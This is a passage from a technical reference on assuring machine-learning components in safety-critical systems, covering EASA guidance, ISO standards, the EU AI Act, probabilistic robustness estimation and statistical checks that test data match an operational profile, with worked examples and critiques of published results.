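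The applicant starts by defining the ODD's parameters under Objective DA-03, and EASA expects the definition to include their ranges and any dependencies between them. The applicant then writes requirements for the data under Objective DA-04, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training and test sets. A later objective, DM-08, adds a check that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate.

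EASA's guidance on meeting objective DM-07 treats completeness and representativeness separately. For completeness, an applicant can divide the space of operating parameters into boxes and count the data points in each. Under DM-07-2, representativeness means that the data were sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". The qualification in brackets is necessary because uniform sampling in the ordinary sense would repeat the error that Hamlet warned against. EASA names several statistical tests of fit, covered in a later section, and wants applicants to set requirements for the method beforehand so that they don't pick a favourable one afterwards.

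EASA's guidance implies an operational profile, because an applicant can hardly check data against the right distribution without having one. However, EASA doesn't tell applicants to list the frequencies in the operational design domain (ODD). It acknowledges that getting reliable information about those frequencies is among the main difficulties, and it expects a good deal of expert judgement.

The confidence statement comes under objective LM-04, which asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Let G be the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. A generalisation bound has the form

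P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the probability of drawing a data set so unlucky that the gap is larger. One classical bound that EASA cites is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With d at one million, N at ten million and δ at 1%, the bound is 0.55, which allows the error rate in operation to be 55 percentage points worse than in training. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large.

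For now, EASA suggests using a bound from the test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality reduces the gap to 1.5 percentage points at the same δ. Both calculations assume that the data come from the distribution the system will meet in operation, so EASA treats assessing the data's representativeness as a prerequisite for a bound.

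*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. The paper's own framework, which was tried on a collision-avoidance system, requires the ODD to contain both the ranges and the distributions of the operating parameters. Adding distributions would turn an ODD into something close to an operational profile, but separate distributions for each parameter would still leave out how often conditions occur together.

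EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA then published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or no human, and comments were due by 12 August.

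For a September conference, EASA (2026) drew up questions that aviation authorities could ask applicants. They include how the applicant selected the data sets and made them representative, and how data drift would be detected after deployment. None of the questions asks for the expected frequencies.

### Road vehicles

ISO 34503, published in 2023, sets out how to specify an ODD for automated driving. It arranges conditions in a hierarchy under scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. It uses "ODD" in the sense given earlier and adds the target operational domain (TOD), the real-world conditions the system may meet in its intended area of use.

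Suppose a developer designs a shuttle bus for dry roads in towns and on motorways, and a city wants to run it in the centre. The city's target operational domain (TOD) includes rain, which is outside the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). Motorways are in the ODD but not the TOD, so motorway tests are of little use to the city. If the operator parks the shuttle whenever it rains, the operational profile should cover only the dry hours. If it rains 20% of the time, a dry-weather condition that occurs in 8% of all hours occurs in 8/80, or 10%, of the hours in service.

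"ODD" has a different meaning in aviation. Werner and colleagues explain that EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain, and uses "ODD" for the more detailed description specific to the machine-learning component. An ODD for a landing aid might include camera contrast and vibration blur. A claim that cites an ODD should therefore specify the system or component the ODD applies to.

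Two other documents concern the safety argument more than the conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and treats representativeness as a data set property that developers should specify. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The case includes the ODD, but developers choose and defend their own statistical criteria. An operational profile would fit well there, and a reviewer could reasonably object if it were missing.

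### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only law among these documents. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", with "appropriate statistical properties". The data must also account for the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the system's intended use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

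Article 10 thus comes close to requiring frequencies, since proportions are a statistical property. But neither article requires the provider to publish the mix of inputs behind the declared accuracy or to attach a confidence level. The provider of the speech recogniser above could declare an accuracy of 96%, and a buyer whose callers were mostly men would have no way to adjust that figure for those callers.

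The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already under EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current text for the binding date. Aviation follows a separate route, in which the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 15.

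The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the Act. Their committee on AI also collaborated on Part 2 of the ISO series. Providers who follow a standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal, so following the ISO draft would not by itself establish compliance.

### How the documents compare

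| Document | Domain | Frequencies | Evidence of representativeness | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (overview only) | Input conditions of interest | Data should span the distribution | Human judgement, no general method | Suggests a statistical test |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Required | Not part of the domain | Recommended for training data, no test | Uses proofs instead |
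| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Required | Optional | Required, no test | Not required |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Expected | Implied by "the right distribution" | Expected, with suggested tests | Expected, as a generalisation bound |
| ISO 34503 | Required | Not required | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Expected | Left to the developer | Expected as a property of the data | Left to the developer |
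| UL 4600 | Required | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Intended purpose and setting | "Appropriate statistical properties" | Required, no method | Not required |

### A model declaration

Assessors can declare more than these documents require. The declaration below is for an invented speech recogniser in railway ticket machines. Its entries on the domain, the threshold, the choice of data and later re-testing address requirements in the ISO draft. The frequencies, their source, the sample size, the confidence level and the permitted change go beyond the draft.

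| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Recogniser version 2.3, with the ticket machine's own microphone and processor |
| Input and failure | One spoken request. A failure is a wrong destination, according to two listeners |
| Domain | Adults speaking the German of Germany, in station noise up to 80 decibels. Above that, the machine offers only its touchscreen |
| Operational profile | Shares of requests: 50% from men, 50% from women. For each sex, 70% in quiet and 30% in noise |
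| Source of the profile | Six weeks of counts at 20 stations in spring 2026. No data on regional accents |
| Test sampling | 500 men and 500 women, drawn at random from station users, with noise in the profile's proportions |
| Independence | One request per speaker, so 1,000 separate speakers |
| Check of representativeness | Noise and time of day compared with the station counts, using a test and pass mark chosen beforehand. Accents not checked |
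| Acceptance rule | Failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, after exactly 1,000 requests |
| Result | 18 failures among men and 12 among women, or 3.0% overall. Upper bound 4.1% |
| Permitted change | Up to 57% men, if nothing else changes |
| Review | 500 requests from actual use every quarter. The claim lapses if the share of men passes 57% or the microphone changes |

The assessor can calculate the permitted change from separate upper bounds on the failure rates for men and women, which are 5.6% and 4.2%. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold together at least 95% of the time. If men make up a share q of users, the overall failure rate is at most 5.6q + 4.2(1 − q) per cent, which reaches 5% when q is about 0.57. With 80% men, the measured rates would average 3.4%, but the bound would be 5.3%, so the assessor could not claim a failure rate of at most 5% without testing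 more men.

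## How does robustness around single inputs become a claim about operation?

The speech recogniser's declaration is based on 1,000 requests drawn at random from users. Developers of neural networks often have local robustness scores instead, each for disturbances of one particular input. Suppose a sign detector fails on 20% of slightly disturbed photographs of a snow-covered sign, but on only 0.1% of slightly disturbed photographs of a clean sign. If the snow-covered sign accounts for one input in a million and the clean sign for one in ten, the clean sign will cause 500 times as many failures in use. Local scores are therefore weak evidence about operation until developers weight each one by how often such inputs occur.

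### Estimating the probability of failure around one input

Formal verification checks whether any permitted disturbance can make a network fail. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead estimated how probable a failure is. Their method needs a distribution of disturbed inputs, called the input model, and a function s(x) that is at least zero if and only if the network fails on x. For an image classifier, s(x) can be the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one.

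Random sampling is slow when failures are very rare. Webb and colleagues therefore adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw N disturbed inputs from the input model and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the highest 10% of these values reach, and keep only those inputs, which are the closest to failing.
3. Copy them until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it.
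4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares kept at each stage.

If nine stages keep 10% each and 30% of the last batch fails, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 billion.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was supposed to satisfy 500 properties, and formal methods showed that 172 of them had exceptions. Splitting found an exception to each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain random sampling took about three minutes and 10 billion samples per property, and found no exception for eight of them.

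When no failure exists, the procedure would never end, so it stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below a chosen threshold. In one experiment on handwritten digits, that threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Such a probability holds only under the chosen input model.

### The noise model is an assumption

Suppose a classifier is given a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and fails whenever the picture's average brightness falls by more than 12. Suppose also that engineers know each pixel's brightness can be off by up to 16 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely.

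If the errors come from electronic noise, they are independent from pixel to pixel and almost cancel out in the average of 1,024 pixels. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of failure below 10⁻¹²⁵. If they come from a change in exposure, all the pixels shift together, and the classifier fails whenever the shift lies between −16 and −12, which happens 4/32, or 12.5%, of the time. Both models are plausible and give every pixel the same distribution of errors, so measuring pixels one at a time could not distinguish them. *PROVEN* (2018), for example, offers probabilistic certificates for independent bounded noise, which would cover the electronic noise but not the exposure change.

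Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a real network, ResNet18, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They limited every disturbance to 16/255 of the brightness range and counted only photographs that the network classified correctly before any disturbance.

| Disturbance within the same limit | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
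| Laplace noise | 95.13% |
| Noise distribution fitted to cause failures | 76.29% |
| Deliberate attack on each picture | 0% |

Changing the noise distribution raised the failure rate from 2.8% to 23.7%. For the fourth row, a program adjusted a flexible mixture of Gaussian distributions to raise the network's failure rate as far as it could. This is more cautious than assuming uniform noise, but accuracy can still fall below 76.29%. In another run, where the noise depended on the picture's class, the program found a distribution that lowered accuracy to 64.88%. The result also depends on which distributions are allowed. If every distribution within the limit is allowed, including one that always produces the worst disturbance, the measure becomes adversarial robustness.

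### From cells to a failure rate in operation

Zhao and colleagues devised a way to combine local scores with an operational profile. They demonstrated it on a challenge from Siemens Mobility. Each input in the challenge is a point in a unit square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessor must bound the probability that a trained classifier mislabels the next random point.

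1. **Cut the input space into cells.** The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. Zhao and colleagues chose a slightly smaller cell "radius" of 0.004, which in this example is the length of a cell's side, and got 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. No cell then contains known points from both classes.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability in operation, q_i.** Kernel density estimation replaces every data point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The height of the total at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives q_i. Repeating this on resampled data gives its variance.
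3. **Find each cell's true label.** If the cell contains data, their label applies. If it's empty, the classifier labels random points in it and the majority wins. If later data put both labels in one cell, the assessor assumes that the classifier always fails there.
4. **Estimate each cell's failure rate, r_i.** The assessor draws random points from the cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. The count also gives a variance.
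5. **Add up the products.** The estimated failure rate is the sum of q_i r_i over all cells.

The last step must also carry the uncertainty in both estimates into the result. Write E for an estimate and V for its variance. If all the estimates are independent, then

E[R_Q] = Σ E[q_i] E[r_i]

V[R_Q] = Σ (E[r_i]² V[q_i] + E[q_i]² V[r_i] + V[q_i] V[r_i])

The first term of the variance reflects uncertainty about how often inputs fall in the cell, and the second reflects uncertainty about how often the classifier fails there. The upper bound is E[R_Q] + z√V[R_Q], with z = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

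The table shows the result for the Siemens example and for two further artificial datasets, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

| | Siemens example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over cells, unweighted | 0.298% | 0.803% | 0.474% |
| Estimated failure rate, weighted by q_i | 0.489% | 0.829% | 0.525% |
| Published 97.5% upper bound | 0.490% | 0.832% | 0.525% |
| Bound recalculated from the published variance | about 0.9% | about 1.6% | about 0.8% |
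| Error on the ordinary test set | 1.80% | 8.00% | 0.79% |

Weighting raises the Siemens estimate by almost two-thirds because the classifier's mistakes cluster near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The published bounds are suspiciously tight. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Either the bounds are wrong or the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the variances are right, the Siemens bound should be about 0.9%.

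The gap between these estimates and the test error is harder to explain. If the test points came from the operational profile, the test error estimates the same failure rate, so the two should agree apart from sampling error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, but a robust classifier would have a low test error too. A more likely cause is the vote in empty cells. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the cell's failure rate comes out as zero. The dense dataset, which should leave fewer cells empty, has by far the smallest gap. An assessor who got such results should trust the test error over these estimates.

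### Which assumptions fail for images

The method makes six assumptions, and photographs strain most of them.

| Assumption | With photographs |
|---|---|
| The data are a random sample from the operational profile | Usually false, since developers balance the classes |
| The data reveal how far apart different classes lie | The smallest distance seen can only shrink as data accumulate |
| Each cell has one true label | Plausible if the cells are small enough |
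| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Nobody can check this in cells without labelled data |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Doubtful for lighting or blur |
| All the estimates are independent | False for neighbouring cells |

The mismatch between the data and the profile is the easiest to correct. Step 2 needs no labels, so an assessor can estimate the profile from unlabelled operational data and keep the labelled data for step 3.

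Independence fails even in the Siemens example. The bumps had a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so one data point affects the estimated probability of many neighbouring cells. If the classifier's failures cluster in one area, errors in those probabilities tend to add up, and the formula gives too small a variance. In the extreme case of 100 equally important cells with perfectly correlated errors, the true standard error would be ten times the calculated one. Zhao and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify, but consider the model useful as a first approximation.

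Empty cells are a much bigger problem. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and even splitting the range of each number in two produces about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Almost all of them are empty, and most will stay empty because they cover only meaningless patterns of pixels.

To get around this, Zhao and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise a picture in a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used 8 numbers per picture for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimated the profile over these summaries and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. They estimated failure rates of 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, against test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%, but gave no confidence bounds for these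 estimates.

Untested cells limit the claim just as conditions missing from an ontology do. If the untested cells hold 1% of the probability, a cautious assessor can't claim a failure rate below 1%.

### The follow-up and its case studies

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, gave up on covering the whole space. They placed one small region around each available picture, after passing it through the autoencoder, and drew k regions at random. They measured each region's failure rate by multilevel splitting and averaged the results, weighting each region by its estimated density w_i:

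estimated failure rate = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately disturbed pictures.

| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

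The estimates plausibly show that adversarial training makes a network more stable around the images used, but they are hard to believe as failure rates in operation. The MNIST network got 2.35% of new digits wrong, about 50 times the estimated rate. The robustness test used 70,000 regions, which is the total number of digits in MNIST, including the 60,000 the network had trained on.

The weights are also a problem because the method assumes that the pictures are a random sample from the profile. Common kinds of picture already appear more often in such a sample, so weighting by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose nine pictures in ten are of an easy kind with a 1% failure rate, the rest are of a hard kind with a 10% rate, and the two kinds occupy equally large regions. A plain average would converge on the true failure rate of 1.9%, but the weighted average converges on 1.1%.

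Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots and a medical tool. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in pictures, such as a pipe and the vehicle's docking cage. Each picture consisted of 196,608 numbers, which an autoencoder reduced to eight. Adversarial training lowered the vehicle's estimated failure rate, but the detector's average precision on test pictures (maximum 1) fell from 0.917 to 0.854. For a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801 overall and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make a system less reliable.

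The medical tool, CORONET, predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. It has only 11 inputs, which made a direct check possible, and the method's estimate agreed with plain random sampling of 100,000 cases. This agreement is good evidence that the calculation works in few dimensions, but it can't validate the operational profiles of the two vehicles.

Successive camera frames from the vehicles are nearly identical, so Dong and colleagues count as an input only the frame in which an object first becomes visible enough to classify. This makes the inputs closer to independent. They also use fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine, to trace how a misclassification could bring the underwater vehicle too close to a pipe. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, still treats this step from a model's robustness to a system's safety as a challenge.

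### Averaging without cells

More recent work avoids estimating a density. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, define "tower robustness" as the probability that a model answers correctly on a random point near a randomly drawn input. This is one minus the failure rate on inputs with added noise.

Much earlier work measured something else. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, for instance, required a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution. The share of robust inputs does not determine the failure rate, because the network may fail rarely or constantly around the remaining ones. Mu and Lim derive limits that connect the two. Let A be the probability that a random input passes a statistical test for having at most a share κ of failures around it, where the test errs in either direction with probability below α.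 Tower robustness then lies between

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α) and 1 − κ + κA/(1 − α)

With A = 90%, κ = 1% and α = 5%, the limits are 80.1% and 99.9%. This interval is too wide for most safety claims. An assessor who only wants the average can draw one random input and one random disturbance per test, count the failures, and use the ordinary confidence bound from the start of this reference.

That avoids empty cells and the double counting of frequencies, but it still relies on assumptions about inputs and noise. Mu and Lim use uniform noise. They also remark that MNIST is best seen as a sample of digits written by American employees and high school students, which may not resemble the handwriting a postal service in another country receives. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) offers a quick measure that suggests, with high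 probability, an upper limit on a network's mean squared error under a given disturbance. The limit is for a particular dataset, so the source of the data matters here too.

### Failures that users are likely to meet

Local robustness tests also help developers find failures to fix. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong, and many tools search for as many of these as possible. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should look for "operational" ones, which are relatively likely to occur in use. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal use to appear, so fixing them would hardly change the failure rate.

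Operational adversarial examples are only some of the realistic ones. For example, a photograph of a camel on a railway line is realistic, but a camera on a German train will almost never take one. If a cell has probability q_i and failure rate r_i, removing all its failures lowers the overall failure rate by q_i r_i. Removing all failures from a cell that receives one input in a thousand and fails on 10% of them therefore lowers the overall rate 100,000 times as much as doing so for a cell that receives one input in a billion and always fails.

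Zhao and colleagues propose a loop of five steps: learn the profile, pick starting inputs that are both common and likely to be near failures, search around them for realistic failures, retrain the network, and assess its reliability. Because a profile is rarely detailed enough to rank inputs within a cell, they rank them by a measure of how natural each input looks. They exclude malicious attackers, whose choices are hard to describe by a distribution. Their paper presents the plan without experiments. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) later introduced a method that picks starting inputs by how common their features are and how vulnerable the network is there, then accounts for the pixel distribution. In experiments, the method found more imperceptible failures, and improved robustness more, than methods that ignored the input distribution or used only one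 level of it.

The assessor can't use failures found this way directly to estimate a failure rate, because the search targeted them. Sampling schemes that favour failures need a correction, which a later section explains. Retraining also changes the network, so the assessor must test the new version before claiming that its failure rate has fallen.

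## How can an assessor check that the test sample matches deployment?

Every failure rate so far depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Those frequencies can be wrong because the test data don't follow the declared operational profile, or because the profile doesn't describe real use, and each possibility needs its own check. An assessor can compare the test data with the profile before release, but comparing the profile with real use requires observations from where the system will work, which are often scarce.

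Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. In the ticket-machine example, exactly 30% of the test requests might come from noisy stations, as the profile declares. If building work then raises the share of real requests from noisy stations to half, the test sample still matches the profile, but the profile no longer matches deployment.

Completeness and representativeness also need separate checks, because a dataset can have one without the other. For example, a random sample of 5,000 operations from Musa's call-forwarding profile is representative but will almost certainly miss recovery from a hardware failure. Adding 50 recoveries would cover that operation but give it about 10,000 times its share of the profile. An assessor can avoid this conflict by keeping two test sets, a random sample for estimating the failure rate and a collection of rare cases.

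### Tests of fit and measures of distance

The oldest check of test data against a profile is the chi-squared test. Let d_i be the share of inputs that the profile declares for class i, s_i the share in the test sample, and n the number of test inputs. The statistic is

χ² = n Σ (s_i − d_i)² / d_i

In the ticket machine's declared profile, 30% of requests occur in noise. If 33 of 100 test requests are noisy, χ² is 0.43. For random samples from the profile, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this sample passes at the usual 5% level. If 330 of 1,000 requests are noisy, the proportions are the same but χ² is 4.29, and the sample fails.

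The chi-squared test therefore measures how sure an assessor can be that some difference exists, which grows with the sample. Two other measures describe the size of the difference. Cramér's V removes the sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up logarithms instead:

KL = Σ d_i ln(d_i / s_i)

Both are zero when the shares match exactly. In the ticket-machine example, V is 0.065 and KL is 0.002 for either sample. KL rises steeply when the sample contains very little of a class in the profile, and becomes infinite when it contains none.

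### The collision-avoidance study

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied all three measures at the German Aerospace Center. Their data came from simulated flights with two experimental neural networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid another: VCAS, which issues climb and descend instructions, and HCAS, which issues horizontal ones. The simulations began about 55 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the aircraft started to manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. Earlier experiments had produced the 1.97 million rows of data for other purposes, so nobody had designed them to be representative.

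The method first requires a target distribution for each input. Stefani and colleagues prefer to take it from real flights, then reference simulations, then physical reasoning, and only then expert judgement. In this demonstration, they relied on engineering assumptions and expert judgement. Time to closest approach falls steadily during an encounter, so recordings made at regular intervals should be spread evenly across its values. They assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's own vertical speed because extreme climbs and descents are rare.

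They then divided most inputs into 100 bins and ran the chi-squared test on time to closest approach in the VCAS data, which they knew to be almost uniform. This input failed the test at every number of bins they tried, with p-values many orders of magnitude below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large in a random sample from the target. A test that rejects even the best-matched input can't separate good data from bad, so they dropped it and used KL and V. The p-values were also doubtful because the test assumes independent observations, and successive rows from one flight are nearly identical.

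Their proposed ratings are as follows.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The next table gives the results. Its last column is a recalculation of V.

| Input | Target | Bins filled | KL | Published V | V, recalculated |
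|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) | 1.67 (fail) |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) | 2.35 (fail) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) | 0.01 (excellent) |
| HCAS: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) | 0.21 (moderate) |
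| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) | 2.77 (fail) |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) | 5.54 (fail) |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) | 0.09 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) | 0.06 (excellent) |

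The published values of V don't fit the published formula. With V at 0.0013 and at most 1.97 million rows, χ² could be at most about 3, whereas a test with 100 bins rejects only above 123. The values would fit if the program also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and the paper mentions normalising by degrees of freedom. With 100 bins, undoing that division makes V about ten times larger. Stefani and colleagues say V gives milder ratings than KL because empty bins inflate KL, but when V is recalculated, the same four inputs fail on both measures.

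Relative altitude shows how a nearly complete dataset can be unrepresentative. The data fill almost 90% of the bins, but most of the recorded altitudes are within 500 feet of the other aircraft's, while the target profile spreads broadly over 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude, so part of the failure reflects their own assumption, and the target may be wrong. An assessor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether to correct the data or the profile.

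The final rule from Stefani and colleagues first requires every bin to contain at least one sample, then requires both distances to be within tolerance, for example "good" or better. The first requirement rules out empty bins, which make KL infinite unless each zero share is replaced with an arbitrary value that affects the result. They used one in a million, which makes KL about 0.08 (good) if the only fault is an empty bin with a 1% target. With one in a billion, the same data would score 0.15 (moderate).

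The ratings are rules of thumb, as Stefani and colleagues say, and have no direct link to the failure rate. Suppose fog makes up 1% of real use but only 0.1% of the test inputs, and all other conditions keep their relative proportions. KL is then 0.014 and V is 0.09, and both are rated "excellent". If the system fails half the time in fog and never otherwise, the test gives a failure rate of 0.05%, while users experience 0.5%. Small classes barely affect either measure but may contain most of the failures. A later section works out how much the failure rate can change for a given distance.

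### A pass or fail verdict

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had earlier tried goodness-of-fit tests in their ForMuLA project (2023), on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of individual flight phases with normal distributions specified in the operational design domain (ODD). Its main example was the chi-squared test, but it also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests. Each gave a pass or fail at a fixed significance level.

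The ForMuLA report described weaknesses in its chi-squared test. Data could fail the test even when they looked like the target on a graph, and a different significance level could reverse the result but needed its own justification. The test was also less reliable because the dataset was small, with few or no expected observations in some bins. The result was therefore a poor guide to whether the data matched the target, both with the small dataset in ForMuLA and with a large one at the German Aerospace Center.

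A distance is more informative because an assessor can see how large the mismatch is and which bins cause it. But someone has to choose the largest acceptable distance, and a distance computed from a small sample is uncertain. A bin passes under Stefani and colleagues' rule with a single observation, and they leave setting a minimum number per bin to future work.

### When real use is only partly known

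For the second check, the assessor has to estimate what deployment is like. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for comparing a suite of driving scenarios with the target operational domain (TOD), counting only conditions that also lie within the ODD. The method gives an interval instead of a single distance.

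Their example has five factors with two values each: weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. That makes 2⁵ = 32 joint categories, such as clear weather on a highway by day with light traffic at low speed. Some factors depend on others. For instance, the assumed chance of adverse weather is 25% on highways and 37.5% on urban roads.

The assessor starts with a guess at each category's share, y_i, and a number n₀ that says how many observations the guess is worth. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. If n observations of real use include k_i in category i, the updated estimate is

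q_i = (n₀ y_i + k_i) / (n₀ + n)

The prior is "imprecise" because the assessor gives a range for n₀, here 5 to 20, and repeats the calculation at both ends. The method also allows a range of guesses y_i, which this example doesn't use. Suppose experts expect a category to make up 4% of driving, and it occurs once in 50 recorded journeys. The estimate is 2.2% when n₀ is 5 and 2.6% when n₀ is 20.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then measure the distance between the suite's shares s_i and these estimates in two ways. The total variation distance is

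TV = ½ Σ |s_i − q_i|

A total variation distance of 0.05 means that no group of categories differs in probability by more than five percentage points between the two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. It stays finite even when a category is empty.

| Prior strength n₀ | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
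|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00000 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.00004 |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that their suite of 1,600 artificial scenarios is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%. That result is strange because they deliberately oversampled difficult conditions, including adverse weather (by a factor of 1.4), urban roads (1.3) and night (1.25).

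The suite's own 1,600 counts were probably also used as the observations of real use. The estimate is then a mixture of the suite and the prior guess, and its distance from the suite is n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) times the distance between the suite and the guess. This explains why the published distance doubles whenever n₀ doubles. All three values imply that the suite and the guess are about 0.37 apart. The stated oversampling factors give a smaller figure, about 0.11, but even that is more than 20 times the largest published distance. The example therefore illustrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence that the suite matches real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that the suite and the estimate of real use often come from the same limited data, which can hide shared biases, and they plan to address this.

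The interval is also too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about how much weight the prior deserves but not sampling error. It uses only the average estimate for each n₀. For the category that occurred once in 50 journeys, the method gave 2.2% to 2.6%, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval from those journeys runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. An assessor could fix this by drawing many possible distributions from each updated prior and reporting the spread of distances. With separate observations of real use, this would be a good version of the second check.

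Public records can help where there are few observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite earlier work that compared recorded drives with map data, weather records, traffic counters and accident databases. Wiesbrock suggests correlation tests on real data to check the dependencies that a profile assumes between conditions.

### Comparing images and other complex inputs

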